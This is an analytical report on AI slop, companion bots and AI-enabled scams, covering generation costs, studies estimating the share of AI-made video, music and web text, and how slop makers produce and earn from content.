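# AI Slop, Companion Bots and AI-Enabled Scams: Scale and Consequences

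## What are AI slop, companion bots and AI-enabled scams, and how is their harm counted?

AI slop, companion bots and AI-enabled scams are three uses of generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request. AI slop is low-quality content that people make in bulk with generative AI, mostly to collect views or money. A companion bot is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or character to users who know it is software. An AI-enabled scam is a fraud in which generative AI produces some of the text, voice, images or video that deceives the victim. Junk entertainment, paid companionship and confidence tricks are much older than generative AI, which has made them cheaper. Much of the difficulty in judging these uses of AI is telling new harm from old.

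*Fruit Love Island* is an example of AI slop. In mid-March 2026 an anonymous TikTok account named Ai Cinema began posting a parody of the dating show *Love Island* with human-like fruit as contestants. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ listed Strawberina and Bananito among the cast, with a green apple as the host. By 24 March the parody's 20 episodes had drawn nearly 300 million views, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-generated ‘Fruit Love Island’ videos go viral on TikTok* (2026). Copycat accounts soon followed, according to The Star's *AI-generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* (2026).

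Replika, an app that the company Luka launched in 2017, is a typical companion bot. The user names a character, chooses its looks and talks to it for as long as they like, and a paid subscription makes the character a romantic partner. The engineering firm Arup was the target of an AI-enabled scam in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call that showed fabricated likenesses of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, is a slower scam in which criminals build affection over weeks of messages, then steer the victim into a fake investment.

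### The tools and the price of one more item

A large language model is an AI system that produces text and conversation. It writes a companion bot's replies, and it can write a scammer's love letters in a language the scammer does not speak. A video generator turns a written description or a still picture into a clip. Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. These tools can make deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. The faces on the Arup call were deepfakes, but an obviously invented character such as a talking banana is not.

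The price of AI-generated video has fallen steeply. In early 2025 Google charged 50 cents a second for its generator Veo 2, or $30 a minute, according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. Its successor, Veo 3, started at 75 cents a second, but Google later cut that to 40 cents, and a faster version to 15, according to AiNews' *Google Cuts Veo 3 Video AI Pricing, Adds Vertical and 1080p Support*. In October 2026 Google listed its newer Gemini Omni Flash at about 10 cents a second. A rival from Elon Musk's company xAI, *grok-imagine-video*, cost 5 cents a second at low resolution and 7 cents at a higher one. These models differ in quality, so the prices are not for the same product, but a buyer who paid $30 for a minute of video in early 2025 could get one for $3 to $6 in 2026.

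Speech and text cost far less. Google's real-time voice model costs half a cent per minute of incoming audio and 1.8 cents per minute of speech it generates, so a twenty-minute call split evenly between the two costs 23 cents. Google bills text by the token, a fragment of a word. At the October 2026 price of its Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite model, a 100-token reply to a 3,000-token conversation costs about a tenth of a cent. Google has announced that the price of its newest synthetic speech will double from January 2027, but it will still be under three cents a minute.

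The effect on what people attempt follows from a simple inequality. An attempt to earn money pays on average when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what a success brings in, and c is the cost of trying. If c is a film crew or a clerk's afternoon, only attempts with fair prospects are worth making. If c is a few cents, it can pay to post clips that almost all fail, or to write to strangers who will almost all ignore the message. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, make a related point about audiences. There is a vast range of specialised content that somebody would happily watch, but most of it has too few viewers to cover the cost of making it, and near-zero cost removes that obstacle.

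However, list prices leave out much of c. A slop maker needs a platform that will show its clips to people, a fraud ring needs accounts for moving stolen money, and a companion company has to find customers.

### Attention, affection and trust

All three activities make money from people's attention, attachment or trust. Slop makers attract attention to earn payments from platforms or sell goods. Companion companies charge for a relationship that users have come to care about. Scammers win people's trust and then steal their money.

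The three differ in what the person at the other end knows. Users of companion bots know they are talking to software, so any complaint concerns what the product does to them over time. A victim of romance-baiting believes a fictitious person is real and would leave on learning the truth. Whether viewers of slop know it is fake depends on the clip. Nobody mistakes Bananito for a real contestant, but *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes content mills producing thousands of patriotic reels during the US war against Iran, and a viewer scrolling past a soldier in a war zone may well take him for real.

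This difference affects how harm is counted. All the money a scam victim sends is a loss. A companion bot subscription is a purchase, and the comfort it brings has to be weighed against any harm it does. Someone who views slop usually loses time but no money.

### The dispute over the word "slop"

Slop meant soft mud in the 1700s, and later food waste and rubbish, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). In the 2010s, users of the forum 4chan applied the word to films and other culture that they thought lazy and uniform, with no AI involved. The word now mixes three ideas: poor quality, AI origin, and an intent to farm views, which means making things only because attention earns money.

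Dictionaries define "slop" differently. Merriam-Webster's definition requires low quality and production by AI, "usually in quantity". Cambridge's requires very low quality and treats AI as typical but not necessary. Oxford's covers language-model output that is "often viewed as being low-quality or inaccurate". None of the three mentions a motive.

Quality is the hardest of the ideas to define. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), asked a panel of experts what made a text slop and sorted the answers into measurable traits. Factuality and repetition each came up in seven answers, wordiness in five, and overly complex or overly simple word choice in one. Kommers and colleagues doubt that any test will ever cleanly separate slop from other content. They instead describe a family resemblance with three typical features: slop looks competent but has little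 substance, takes far less effort than it would without AI, and can be mass-produced. Their description also covers "workslop", the polished but empty memos that employees send to colleagues, which are not made for views.

Ordinary users define slop differently again. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them into themes that could overlap. The largest theme, with 305 items, was defects in the content, such as fused bodies and melting faces, cruelty to animals and children, nonsensical plots, and falsehoods. In 110 items, users blamed platforms for pushing the material at people who had tried to refuse it, and 103 items described resistance, such as blocking channels or tracing who was responsible. Enjoyment and nostalgia for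 an earlier internet accounted for 80. Only 35 items objected to the absence of a human maker as such.

That last number suggests that most complaints concern what people can see, not AI origin alone. It is weak evidence for any wider claim because the sample contains only people who already used an insulting phrase, some of them in forums devoted to mocking AI content, and one researcher did the initial coding. The posts also end a week after OpenAI released its Sora 2 video model, and Li and Banks expect some of the visual defects to fade as generators improve. If the defects fade, complaints about origin and motive may become more prominent.

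The posts are most useful where the criteria for slop conflict. Users approved of an AI image's message of acceptance for transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Its AI origin was enough for them to reject the image. One user praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop", which is a contradiction if slop means low quality. Another conceded that even Elsagate, a notorious wave of disturbing children's videos on YouTube, had "artistry and effort" by comparison. Li and Banks conclude that such disagreement is part of slop, which they define as AI-generated content that has built-in defects, spreads with the help of platform incentives and is contested by its audience.

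*Fruit Love Island* is hard to classify for the same reason. It was clearly made with AI, and it sought an audience with daily episodes and plots that viewers suggested. But the creator stopped production on 28 March, citing abuse and a lack of revenue, according to Cripps in *TikTok Series 'Fruit Love Island' Reveals AI Risk After 300M Views*. The series therefore counts as slop if the definition requires only the pursuit of views, but not if it requires income.

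Some people would rather drop the word "slop". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which sells AI products, wrote in December 2025 that people need to get beyond arguments of "slop vs sophistication", according to the games news site Kotaku. The artist Mat Dryhurst argued in *Why ‘AI Slop’ Is an Easy Scapegoat* (2026) that half the energy people spend complaining about slop would be better spent imagining other ways to appreciate art. Meanwhile, LinkedIn has introduced a button marked "Seems Like AI Slop", according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* coverage. Counting clicks on it would measure what users dislike, whether or not a machine made it.

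### Why people watch it

Many people enjoy the material, including some who call it slop. A film student quoted in The Panther's *Why the internet is going bananas over ‘AI Fruit Love Island’* said her friends were devoted to the series because it combines the familiar mess of reality television with the absurdity of fruit as people. Reddit users in Li and Banks's sample mentioned guilty pleasure, cute cats and cartoonish disasters, and one claimed never to skip such a video, "ironically". Others watch to complain. The Star describes a YouTuber who laughed her way through a review of the fruit series while objecting to the energy and water that data centres use, and her viewing is counted the same as a fan's.

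Kommers and colleagues go further and defend slop as culture. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, but Americans now treat the songs as a national treasure and have given Rockwell a museum. People can use a photorealistic picture of themselves walking on the moon to say something they mean. The history is a fair warning against snobbery, but most kitsch has not aged as well as Rockwell, and the comparison cannot show that any particular clip will. Their other argument, that slop would not keep spreading if it had so little value, is weaker. Makers will keep posting clips that cost next to nothing whether or not anyone wants them, so evidence of demand has to come from what people choose to watch.

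### Supply, exposure, harm and attribution

This report distinguishes supply, exposure, harm and attribution. Supply is how much AI-made material people produce or upload. Exposure is how much of it others are shown or choose to watch, read or hear. Harm is the damage done, whether in money, distress, false belief or lost income. Attribution means finding out how much of that harm would not have happened without generative AI.

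| | Supply | Exposure | Harm | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI slop | Clips, articles or songs made | Views, or minutes watched | False beliefs, wasted time, lost income for human creators | Would viewers have watched other junk instead? |
| Companion bots | Bots on offer | Users, and their hours of use | Dependence, distress, money spent | Were heavy users already lonelier? |
| AI-enabled scams | Messages, calls and fake profiles | People who receive or answer them | Savings lost, debt, shame | Would the same criminals have taken the money anyway? |

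*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates the supply of AI-generated videos at 6.2 to 9.5 billion a year. The estimate combines a 54-day recording of Sora's public feed, a running counter on another company's website, and totals disclosed by six more providers. The paper is about electricity and emissions, so it reasonably leaves delivery to viewers out of its model, since a clip nobody opens has still used power. But the total is a poor measure of slop because it includes good clips, private experiments and discarded drafts, and it doesn't measure audiences.

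Counting supply also requires a way to recognise AI-made files. A provenance signal is metadata or an invisible watermark that lets software identify a file as AI-made. A platform-applied label is a notice that content is AI-made, added by the platform rather than the poster. A count based on the disclosures that platforms require from posters would miss a great deal of slop, because those rules generally cover only clips realistic enough to deceive and exempt content such as a cartoon strawberry.

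Slop can make up a much larger share of a platform's supply than of its exposure, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people upload 10 million videos to a platform in a month and that 4 million of them are slop, or 40% of supply. Viewers watch 40 billion videos in the same month. If the average slop clip gets 100 views, slop accounts for 400 million views, or 1% of exposure. If one hit series received 300 million of those views, the remaining clips, nearly 4 million of them, averaged about 25 views each.

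Suppose that people in the same imaginary country lose $1 billion to scams in a year, and that criminals used generative AI at some stage in cases worth $400 million. That $400 million is accurately described as "AI-enabled losses". In most of those cases, though, AI only tidied the grammar of a script that had worked for years, and without it the criminals would still have taken $360 million. Attributable harm is the observed harm minus the harm that would have occurred without AI. Here it is $40 million, which is a tenth of the AI-enabled losses and 4% of all scam losses.

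The $400 million figure may also be too low, because victims often cannot tell that a message or voice came from software. And if AI enables people to commit fraud that they could not have committed before, all the money they take counts as added harm.

The harm from companion bots is rarely a sum of money, so researchers compare scores on measures such as a loneliness questionnaire. To make studies comparable, they report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap of 1 point is an effect of 0.1, which is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group only about 53 times in 100. Even a large gap between users and non-users would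 not show that the bots caused it, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. Randomly assigning people to use a bot solves this problem, but only for effects that appear before the trial ends.

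## How much of what people see online is AI slop?

Outside researchers cannot directly measure how much of people's time online goes to AI slop, because only the platforms hold full records of what they show users. Researchers have instead counted the files people make or upload and looked for AI-made material in small samples of feeds and search results. For online video, the AI-made shares they found range from about 5% to 59%.

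### AI video

In November 2026, Coignion and colleagues estimated a total of 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos a year, but they measured very little of that total themselves. They recorded 3.3 million public videos on Sora's feed between February and April 2026, a rate of 22 million a year. They also used a website counter from HeyGen, another video generator, which rose by 304,000 videos a day from March to June, or 111 million a year. Together the two services account for 133 million videos a year, about 2% of the low end of the estimate.

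The other 98% comes from figures six companies published about themselves. xAI's Grok Imagine accounts for 3.8 billion of the 6.2 billion. The company reported 1.245 billion clips in the 30 days before 2 February 2026, but the service makes about four versions of a clip for each request, so Coignion and colleagues divided by four. Without that division, Grok Imagine alone would account for about 15 billion clips a year. The total depends heavily on one company's figure for one month, and on the decision to count the versions made for each request as one video. The high end adds 3.3 billion for further growth and for services without usable figures, such as ByteDance's Seedance, whose output the researchers guessed by comparing it with rivals.

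The central estimate for 2026 is 7.16 billion AI clips, almost the same as the number of videos that people upload to YouTube in a year, based on the company's figure of 20 million a day. But the AI clips average about 6.5 seconds, judging by Sora's, while a random sample of YouTube videos averaged 615 seconds. Measured by running time, a year of AI clips equals about 1% of a year of YouTube uploads. This doesn't mean that AI clips make up 1% of YouTube, because many are never posted anywhere.

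Coignion and colleagues estimate the electricity for all this at 724 gigawatt-hours in 2026, with a plausible range of 477 to 1,161. That is about 100 watt-hours a video, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for ten hours. Only a quarter of the electricity goes to generating the clips. Training new models takes a third, and the rest covers idle machines, data-centre overheads and storage. These are all modelled estimates, since no company has published meter readings. The training figure is the least certain because the researchers had to scale up from a few small open-source models.

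### Music on Deezer

The French music service Deezer runs a detector on the tracks it receives and counts what its customers play, so its figures can be used to compare supply with exposure on one platform. In October, Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day. On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, but they account for only 1 to 3% of streams.

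Most of those streams may not come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, people choosing to listen to AI music account for 0.3% of all streams. The true share could be higher, because 85% is Deezer's maximum and comes from the year before.

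Exposure has grown with supply, from a low base. Deezer received 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025. When the daily number passed 30,000 later that year, AI tracks made up 28% of tracks delivered and about 0.5% of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. By April 2026 they made up more than 44% of tracks delivered and 1 to 3% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

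Deezer's rules help keep AI music's share of streams low. The company excludes every track its detector flags from automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, so customers mostly find AI music by searching or following a link. A service that recommended AI tracks like any others would probably have a higher share. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the size of the problem, though its low figure for streams does little to help it sell the detector.

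### Text on the web

The best estimate for text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages dated between January 2019 and August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An estimated 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot (95% interval 22.9 to 24.4%) contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

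Software that detects AI text makes mistakes in both directions, and much of the work went into correcting for them. The basic idea fits in one line:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. If a detector catches 90% of AI pages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 25% of a sample overall, then p is 23.5%. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and let the error rates vary with language, text length and type of site. They estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published text from language models, and missed cases from texts of known origin. Even after this correction, the estimated share of AI pages for 2019 is between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on the group of sites, so the August 2026 figure may be a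 few points too high.

The share of AI text in what people read online may be closer to 12% than to the 24% found across all pages, because people probably read more on central sites, which contain less of it. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. In the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, Yahoo and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. The two outermost tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth. Their sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Links are only a rough guide to visits, however, and the estimate also includes text that a person wrote and a model polished, which is not necessarily slop.

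In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for whole websites whose prose is mostly machine-written, which are closer to slop. They judged each site on 15 of its pages, because a detector that makes mistakes on single pages is much more reliable across many. On sites of known origin, their method misclassified 0.12% of the human-written ones as machine-written. It classified 20.9% of the English-language sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

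He and Govindan also ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025, which is closer to what people see. They found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the queries returned at least one such site in the top 20. They regard both figures as lower bounds because their free detector misses text from the newest models. They did not record which results people click.

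Discussions of slop often cite a much higher figure from the marketing agency Graphite, which found that AI had written nearly half of newly published articles. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* points out that Graphite sells help with search rankings, and that counting readers instead of articles would give a different picture. Graphite's figure also covers only new articles, while the 24% covers every page in the archive, including old ones. AI use also varies by type of publisher. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from summer 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

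### What a new account sees

Most complaints about slop concern short video, and the most quoted numbers come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. In October 2025 its staff opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. A new account has no viewing history, so the test records what YouTube shows someone it knows almost nothing about. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* classified 104 of the 500 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its word for compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often made with AI.

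Kapwing does not state how many of the AI videos were also brainrot, so the share of the feed in at least one of the two groups could be anywhere from a third (if all were) to 54% (if none were). Stat Significant describes Kapwing's figures as shares of all short videos on YouTube, but they cover only the first 500 videos shown to one account.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeats the test on TikTok with data from May 2026 and finds that 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, were slop. The section's heading, "One in Three TikToks a New User Sees Is AI Slop", is plainly a mistake, since the rest of the text uses 59%. The report also calls the 104 YouTube videos "AI brainrot", although the earlier report called them AI-generated and counted brainrot separately.

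The usual formula for sampling error gives the 59% a respectable precision:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a share of 58.8% in a sample of 500 videos, the margin of error is 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 63%. This interval applies only to one account's feed and assumes the videos were independent draws. TikTok chooses videos partly by location, language and the user's reactions to earlier ones, so an account in another country might have seen something quite different.

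Kapwing's two tests cannot establish its claim that TikTok serves new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, because they used one account on each platform, seven months apart. Suppose the share of slop varies between new accounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). The result from a single account could then miss the average by 30 points, and scrolling through another 5,000 videos on that account would barely help. Spreading the same 500 videos over 25 accounts would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

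Kapwing suggests that "sheer saturation" may explain the TikTok result, and notes that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. Coignion and colleagues cite a census that put the number of posts on a single day in April 2024 at 269 million, so 1.3 billion is only about five days' worth. The real total of AI videos must be larger, since labels miss many of them, but the result could also come from a few popular clips filling the feeds of many new users.

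### Slop by topic

Kapwing's staff also reviewed 10,742 TikTok videos by hand. They picked 20 popular categories with at least three popular tags in each, and counted the slop among the videos featured on each tag's page. Slop made up 35.0% of videos in science and education, 33.8% in health and 33.5% in history, but 1.6% in fitness, 1.5% in music and 1.3% in fashion.

The share was highest among children's videos, where 1,147 of 2,000 (57.4%) were classed as slop. It was 97 of 100 under the tag #cartoonkids and about one in ten under #babytok. One clip used Sesame Street characters for a counting lesson in which the numbers did not match the cookies. Kapwing overstates the 57.4% result by presenting it as the share of all TikTok videos aimed at children. The sample contains only videos that TikTok featured under popular tags, and the data do not show what children watched.

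The coding rule probably raises these numbers. Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content made to farm views or sway opinion, but its staff counted any video with "obvious use of AI-generated visuals", along with low-quality compilations that had AI scripts and voices. Under that rule, a carefully made AI cartoon would count as slop, but AI video good enough to pass for real would not. Kapwing reports no check on whether two people would have coded the same video alike, and it benefits from the publicity a striking percentage brings. The differences between categories are still plausible, because the rule is as broad for fashion clips as it is for cartoons.

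### What searches return

The non-profit AI Forensics audited search results instead of feeds, because a feed depends heavily on what its owner has watched. In June 2025 it collected the top 30 results for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #health and #history, using accounts set up to appear to be in Spain, Germany and Poland (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*). Two people coded each post independently, without seeing its labels or hashtags, and discussed every disagreement. After a trial round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts.

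On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (about 25%) contained AI imagery on 16 June, and 161 of 690 (about 23%) did ten days later. Instagram had far less, at 4.9% in the audit's text but between 2% and 3% for each country in its table. These figures are shares of AI imagery, not of slop, because the coders did not judge quality, and about a third of the TikTok posts with AI imagery on 16 June mixed it with other material. The team also chose some hashtags because AI images on those subjects had already attracted attention, so searches on other subjects might have found fewer.

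The marketing agency Hallam reached a similar figure for practical subjects, finding that one in five of more than 1,000 top TikTok videos for search terms such as "doctor advice" and "saving money" were AI-generated or AI-assisted. "AI-assisted" could cover a great deal, and Hallam, like Kapwing, has an interest in attracting attention.

Peer-reviewed evidence covers a narrower subject, biomedical teaching videos. For *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) searched YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 for ten topics that first-year medical students find hard, including the urea cycle and protein structure. They judged 57 of the 1,082 relevant videos (5.3%) to be slop. On YouTube, slop was much more common among Shorts (37 of 279, or 13%) than among ordinary videos (10 of 535, or 2%).

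Jones and colleagues think 5.3% is too low, and the limits of their method support this view. One person screened the videos, often for only 30 seconds, and flagged those with obvious signs of AI, so better-made AI videos would have been missed. They also collected only direct search results, not what the platforms would have suggested next. The figure also reflects a time when free tools for making whole videos were still scarce and most of the slop consisted of stock or AI-made pictures with a synthetic narrator.

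In this study, a video counted as slop if AI made most or all of it and no person seemed to have taken care over its accuracy or usefulness. To apply this definition, two reviewers looked for 16 kinds of problem in the 57 videos and six others that they had found separately. Some errors were absurd, such as the claim that biochemistry allows the sun to rise and set. Others would mislead a beginner, as when one video treated the primary, secondary and tertiary levels of a protein's structure as different types of protein. Another video's narrator read ETC, the abbreviation for the electron transport chain, as "et cetera".

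Jones and colleagues worry most about bad analogies. One video compared a receptor on a cell to the gate of a beehive, which worker bees open to let in the queen. Hives have no such gate, and the queen rarely leaves. A student may think they understand the receptor when they have learned something false. Jones and colleagues also worry about overwrought narration that calls every detail "crucial" or "amazing", so the learner cannot tell what matters. Garbled diagrams and pictures that do not match the narration make the videos harder to follow.

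Jones and colleagues drew these hazards from research on how people learn from video and did not test any students. They mention at least three small studies in which AI-made teaching videos worked about as well as ordinary ones, but experts had edited and checked those videos. The slop also had a small audience. On YouTube, 10 of the 47 slop videos had no likes, and slop got roughly a tenth of the average daily engagement, though view counts vary so widely that the difference could be chance.

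### Why the estimates run from 5% to 59%

| Study | Date of data | Videos examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | February–March 2025 | Search results on biomedical topics, YouTube and TikTok | Obvious AI, made without care | 5.3% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | Top TikTok search results for 13 hashtags | Any AI imagery | 23–25% |
| Kapwing | October 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts on one new account | AI-generated video | 21% |
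| Kapwing | May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos on one new account | Obvious AI visuals, or low-quality AI compilations | 59% |

Some of the increase from the top of the table to the bottom is probably real, because AI video became cheaper and better over those 15 months. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of it is real.

Differences in subject matter alone could explain almost the whole range of estimates. Kapwing applied one rule to one platform in its tag sample, and the share of slop ranged from 1.3% for fashion to 57.4% for children's videos. Enzyme kinetics is a specialised topic with an established supply of lectures by human teachers, whereas a new TikTok account is shown whatever is broadly popular. The gap between Shorts and ordinary videos in the biomedical study indicates that length matters too, so a feed of only short clips will contain more slop than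 a search that returns hour-long lectures.

The rules for counting affect the results less than one might expect. Jones and colleagues used the strictest definition, but every video they identified as likely AI met it, so a looser definition would have left their 5.3% figure unchanged. Only a better way of detecting AI would have raised it.

Whether a person searches or scrolls may matter more. Search results reflect what somebody asked for, while a new account's feed reflects what the platform shows before it has any data on the user. Neither shows what a long-time TikTok user ordinarily sees. People get more or less talking fruit depending on whether they linger over it or swipe past, so a typical user's share could be well above or below 59%.

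Counting views would avoid some of these problems, but a total is hard to interpret without a comparison. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that specialise in AI content and found that their 43,000 posts in one month had drawn 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 views a post. A great many people therefore see such videos, but the researchers chose accounts that post in bulk, so the average is a poor guide to other AI clips. Calculating what share of TikTok viewing the 4.5 billion represents would require the number of views that all TikTok videos received in the same month.

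## Who makes AI slop, and who earns from it?

Most of the AI slop makers that researchers and journalists have traced are individuals or small teams, many of them in Asia. They pay for video generators, often buy lessons from other makers, and depend on platforms that sell advertising alongside the clips.

### From idea to upload

Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes cartoons about a kitten and its muscular father for his YouTube channel, FUNTASTIC YT. In one, the kitten asks to swim in a pool of rainbow slime, and the story ends with the father stuck in it. More than 2 million people have viewed the video. Garilao described his method in a 2025 interview in Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. He thinks up the joke, draws the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with the video generator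 KlingAI, and finishes the clip in editing software. Each video takes an hour or two, and he posts one or two a day.

Other makers work much faster because they copy. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) reports on slop makers in China, whom Jiaru Tang and three colleagues studied between 2023 and 2025. These makers find a clip that has gone viral, work out its formula, and test a few versions before producing it in bulk. They drop any format that fails. A typical maker can produce more than 50 videos a week. In an earlier article on the same trade, Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, described hundreds of TikTok videos of animals doing a "motorbike dance", all animated from one AI template.

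Makers do not have to write the script either. Websites such as Yapper.so sell ready-made prompts along with a video generator. Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old who runs a network of YouTube channels, has automated nearly every step of making six-hour history documentaries with a synthetic narrator in the style of David Attenborough. Each costs him about $60, according to the trade site Search Engine Journal.

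Since September 2026, some makers have avoided the per-second prices of video generators by asking a language model to write a program that draws each frame of an animated explainer. *After One-Click Video* (2026), by a team of professional short-video makers, reports that the team makes three to five videos a day, with a person checking each one. The team's impression that such videos are now flooding in is based on its members' experience, as the platforms have published no numbers.

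Makers then post on many accounts at once, a practice they call an "account matrix". Some of the people Tang and Wikström interviewed took popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, muted them, and added AI narration in languages such as French, Indonesian or Swedish, with each account serving a different country. On YouTube, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified more than two dozen linked channels that posted duplicated videos in sync. Their synthetic hosts presented political news, some of it about events that never happened.

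### How a clip makes money

The most direct income is a share of the platform's advertising revenue, but most AI clips on TikTok don't qualify for it. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program requires an account to have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must last at least a minute and get at least 1,000 views. Most AI clips last five to eight seconds, so a maker has to join eight to twelve of them to fill a minute. One maker generated two versions of a 35-second story about a cat rescuing children buried in cement and ran them back to back.

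Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, applied these rules to the 354 TikTok accounts whose posts drew 4.5 billion views in a month. Only 129 accounts had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and just 62 of those 89 posted any video longer than a minute. The researchers estimate that 13% of the accounts' videos were eligible for payment, so high view counts on TikTok are poor evidence of high pay.

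Makers also earn from sponsored content, advertisements and sales commission, though few of these accounts seemed to do well from them. Among the 383 accounts that Stanusch and colleagues first identified, 12 posted sponsored content or advertisements. Two of the 12 had switched to promoting health supplements, and their engagement fell steeply afterwards. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean YouTube channel that shows cute pets defeating wild animals, carries what looks like a commission link to the online shop Coupang, according to Kapwing.

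Some people make money by selling courses, tools and templates for making slop, whether or not their customers profit. Stanusch and colleagues found 38 accounts whose profiles advertised AI tools or courses. PPC Land, a marketing news site, mentions a $17.99 course on making viral cat videos. According to 404 Media, influencers who sell templates and stock clips claim that spam accounts can earn $10,000 a month with little work.

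Slop can also lead viewers into scams. For *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined more than a hundred Facebook pages that posted many AI images. Some pages sent followers to websites full of advertising. Others tried to sell them products that did not exist or to obtain their personal details. One AI image drew 40 million views in 2023. The images were often harmless, but they attracted an audience that the page's owner could later exploit. Scammers have since used AI images of invented crises to raise money on Facebook, according to Digital Watch's *AI slop’s meteoric rise and the impact of synthetic content in 2026*. Nobody knows how many viewers lose money this way.

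### The makers and their pay

*Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) reported that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images by 2024. These people learned how to make money this way from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. Tang and Wikström also found many slop makers in India, Vietnam and China, and PPC Land adds Thailand, Indonesia and Pakistan. But some of the biggest channels are in rich countries. Cuentos Facinantes, the slop channel with the most subscribers that Kapwing found, is American.

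Part of the attraction is that platforms can pay more than local jobs. Garilao's best month brought in $9,000, more than he would expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job. Others turn to slop because they have little other work. Xiaonan, a Chinese entrepreneur who started after an internet company laid him off, said many of his students were housewives, unemployed people and college students. One maker mentioned driving for Uber and selling on the street. Another, a stay-at-home mother, found making slop more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food.

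| Maker | Output | Income | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garilao, Philippines | One or two clips a day | $9,000 in May 2025, his best month | His own account to Michigan Public |
| Xiaonan, China | Six TikTok accounts | More than $5,500 in July 2024 | His own claim in a tutorial, told by Tang and Wikström |
| Some makers in China | Typically more than 50 videos a week | AUD 2,700 to 7,000 a month | Interviews summarised by the ADM+S Centre |
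| Davis | A network of channels with 2 million views a day | $40,000 to $60,000 a month | Payment records that Fortune reviewed, cited by Search Engine Journal |

Davis's income is the best documented, since journalists saw the payments. Xiaonan's figure is the least reliable, because he was advertising his skills to people who might pay for lessons. All four rows probably overstate what a typical maker earns, since people who earn nothing have less reason to give interviews or tutorials. The Chinese range is the most useful guide to what an ordinary successful maker earns. At 67 US cents to the Australian dollar, it is US$1,800 to US$4,700 a month, or about US$8 to US$22 per video for someone making 50 a week.

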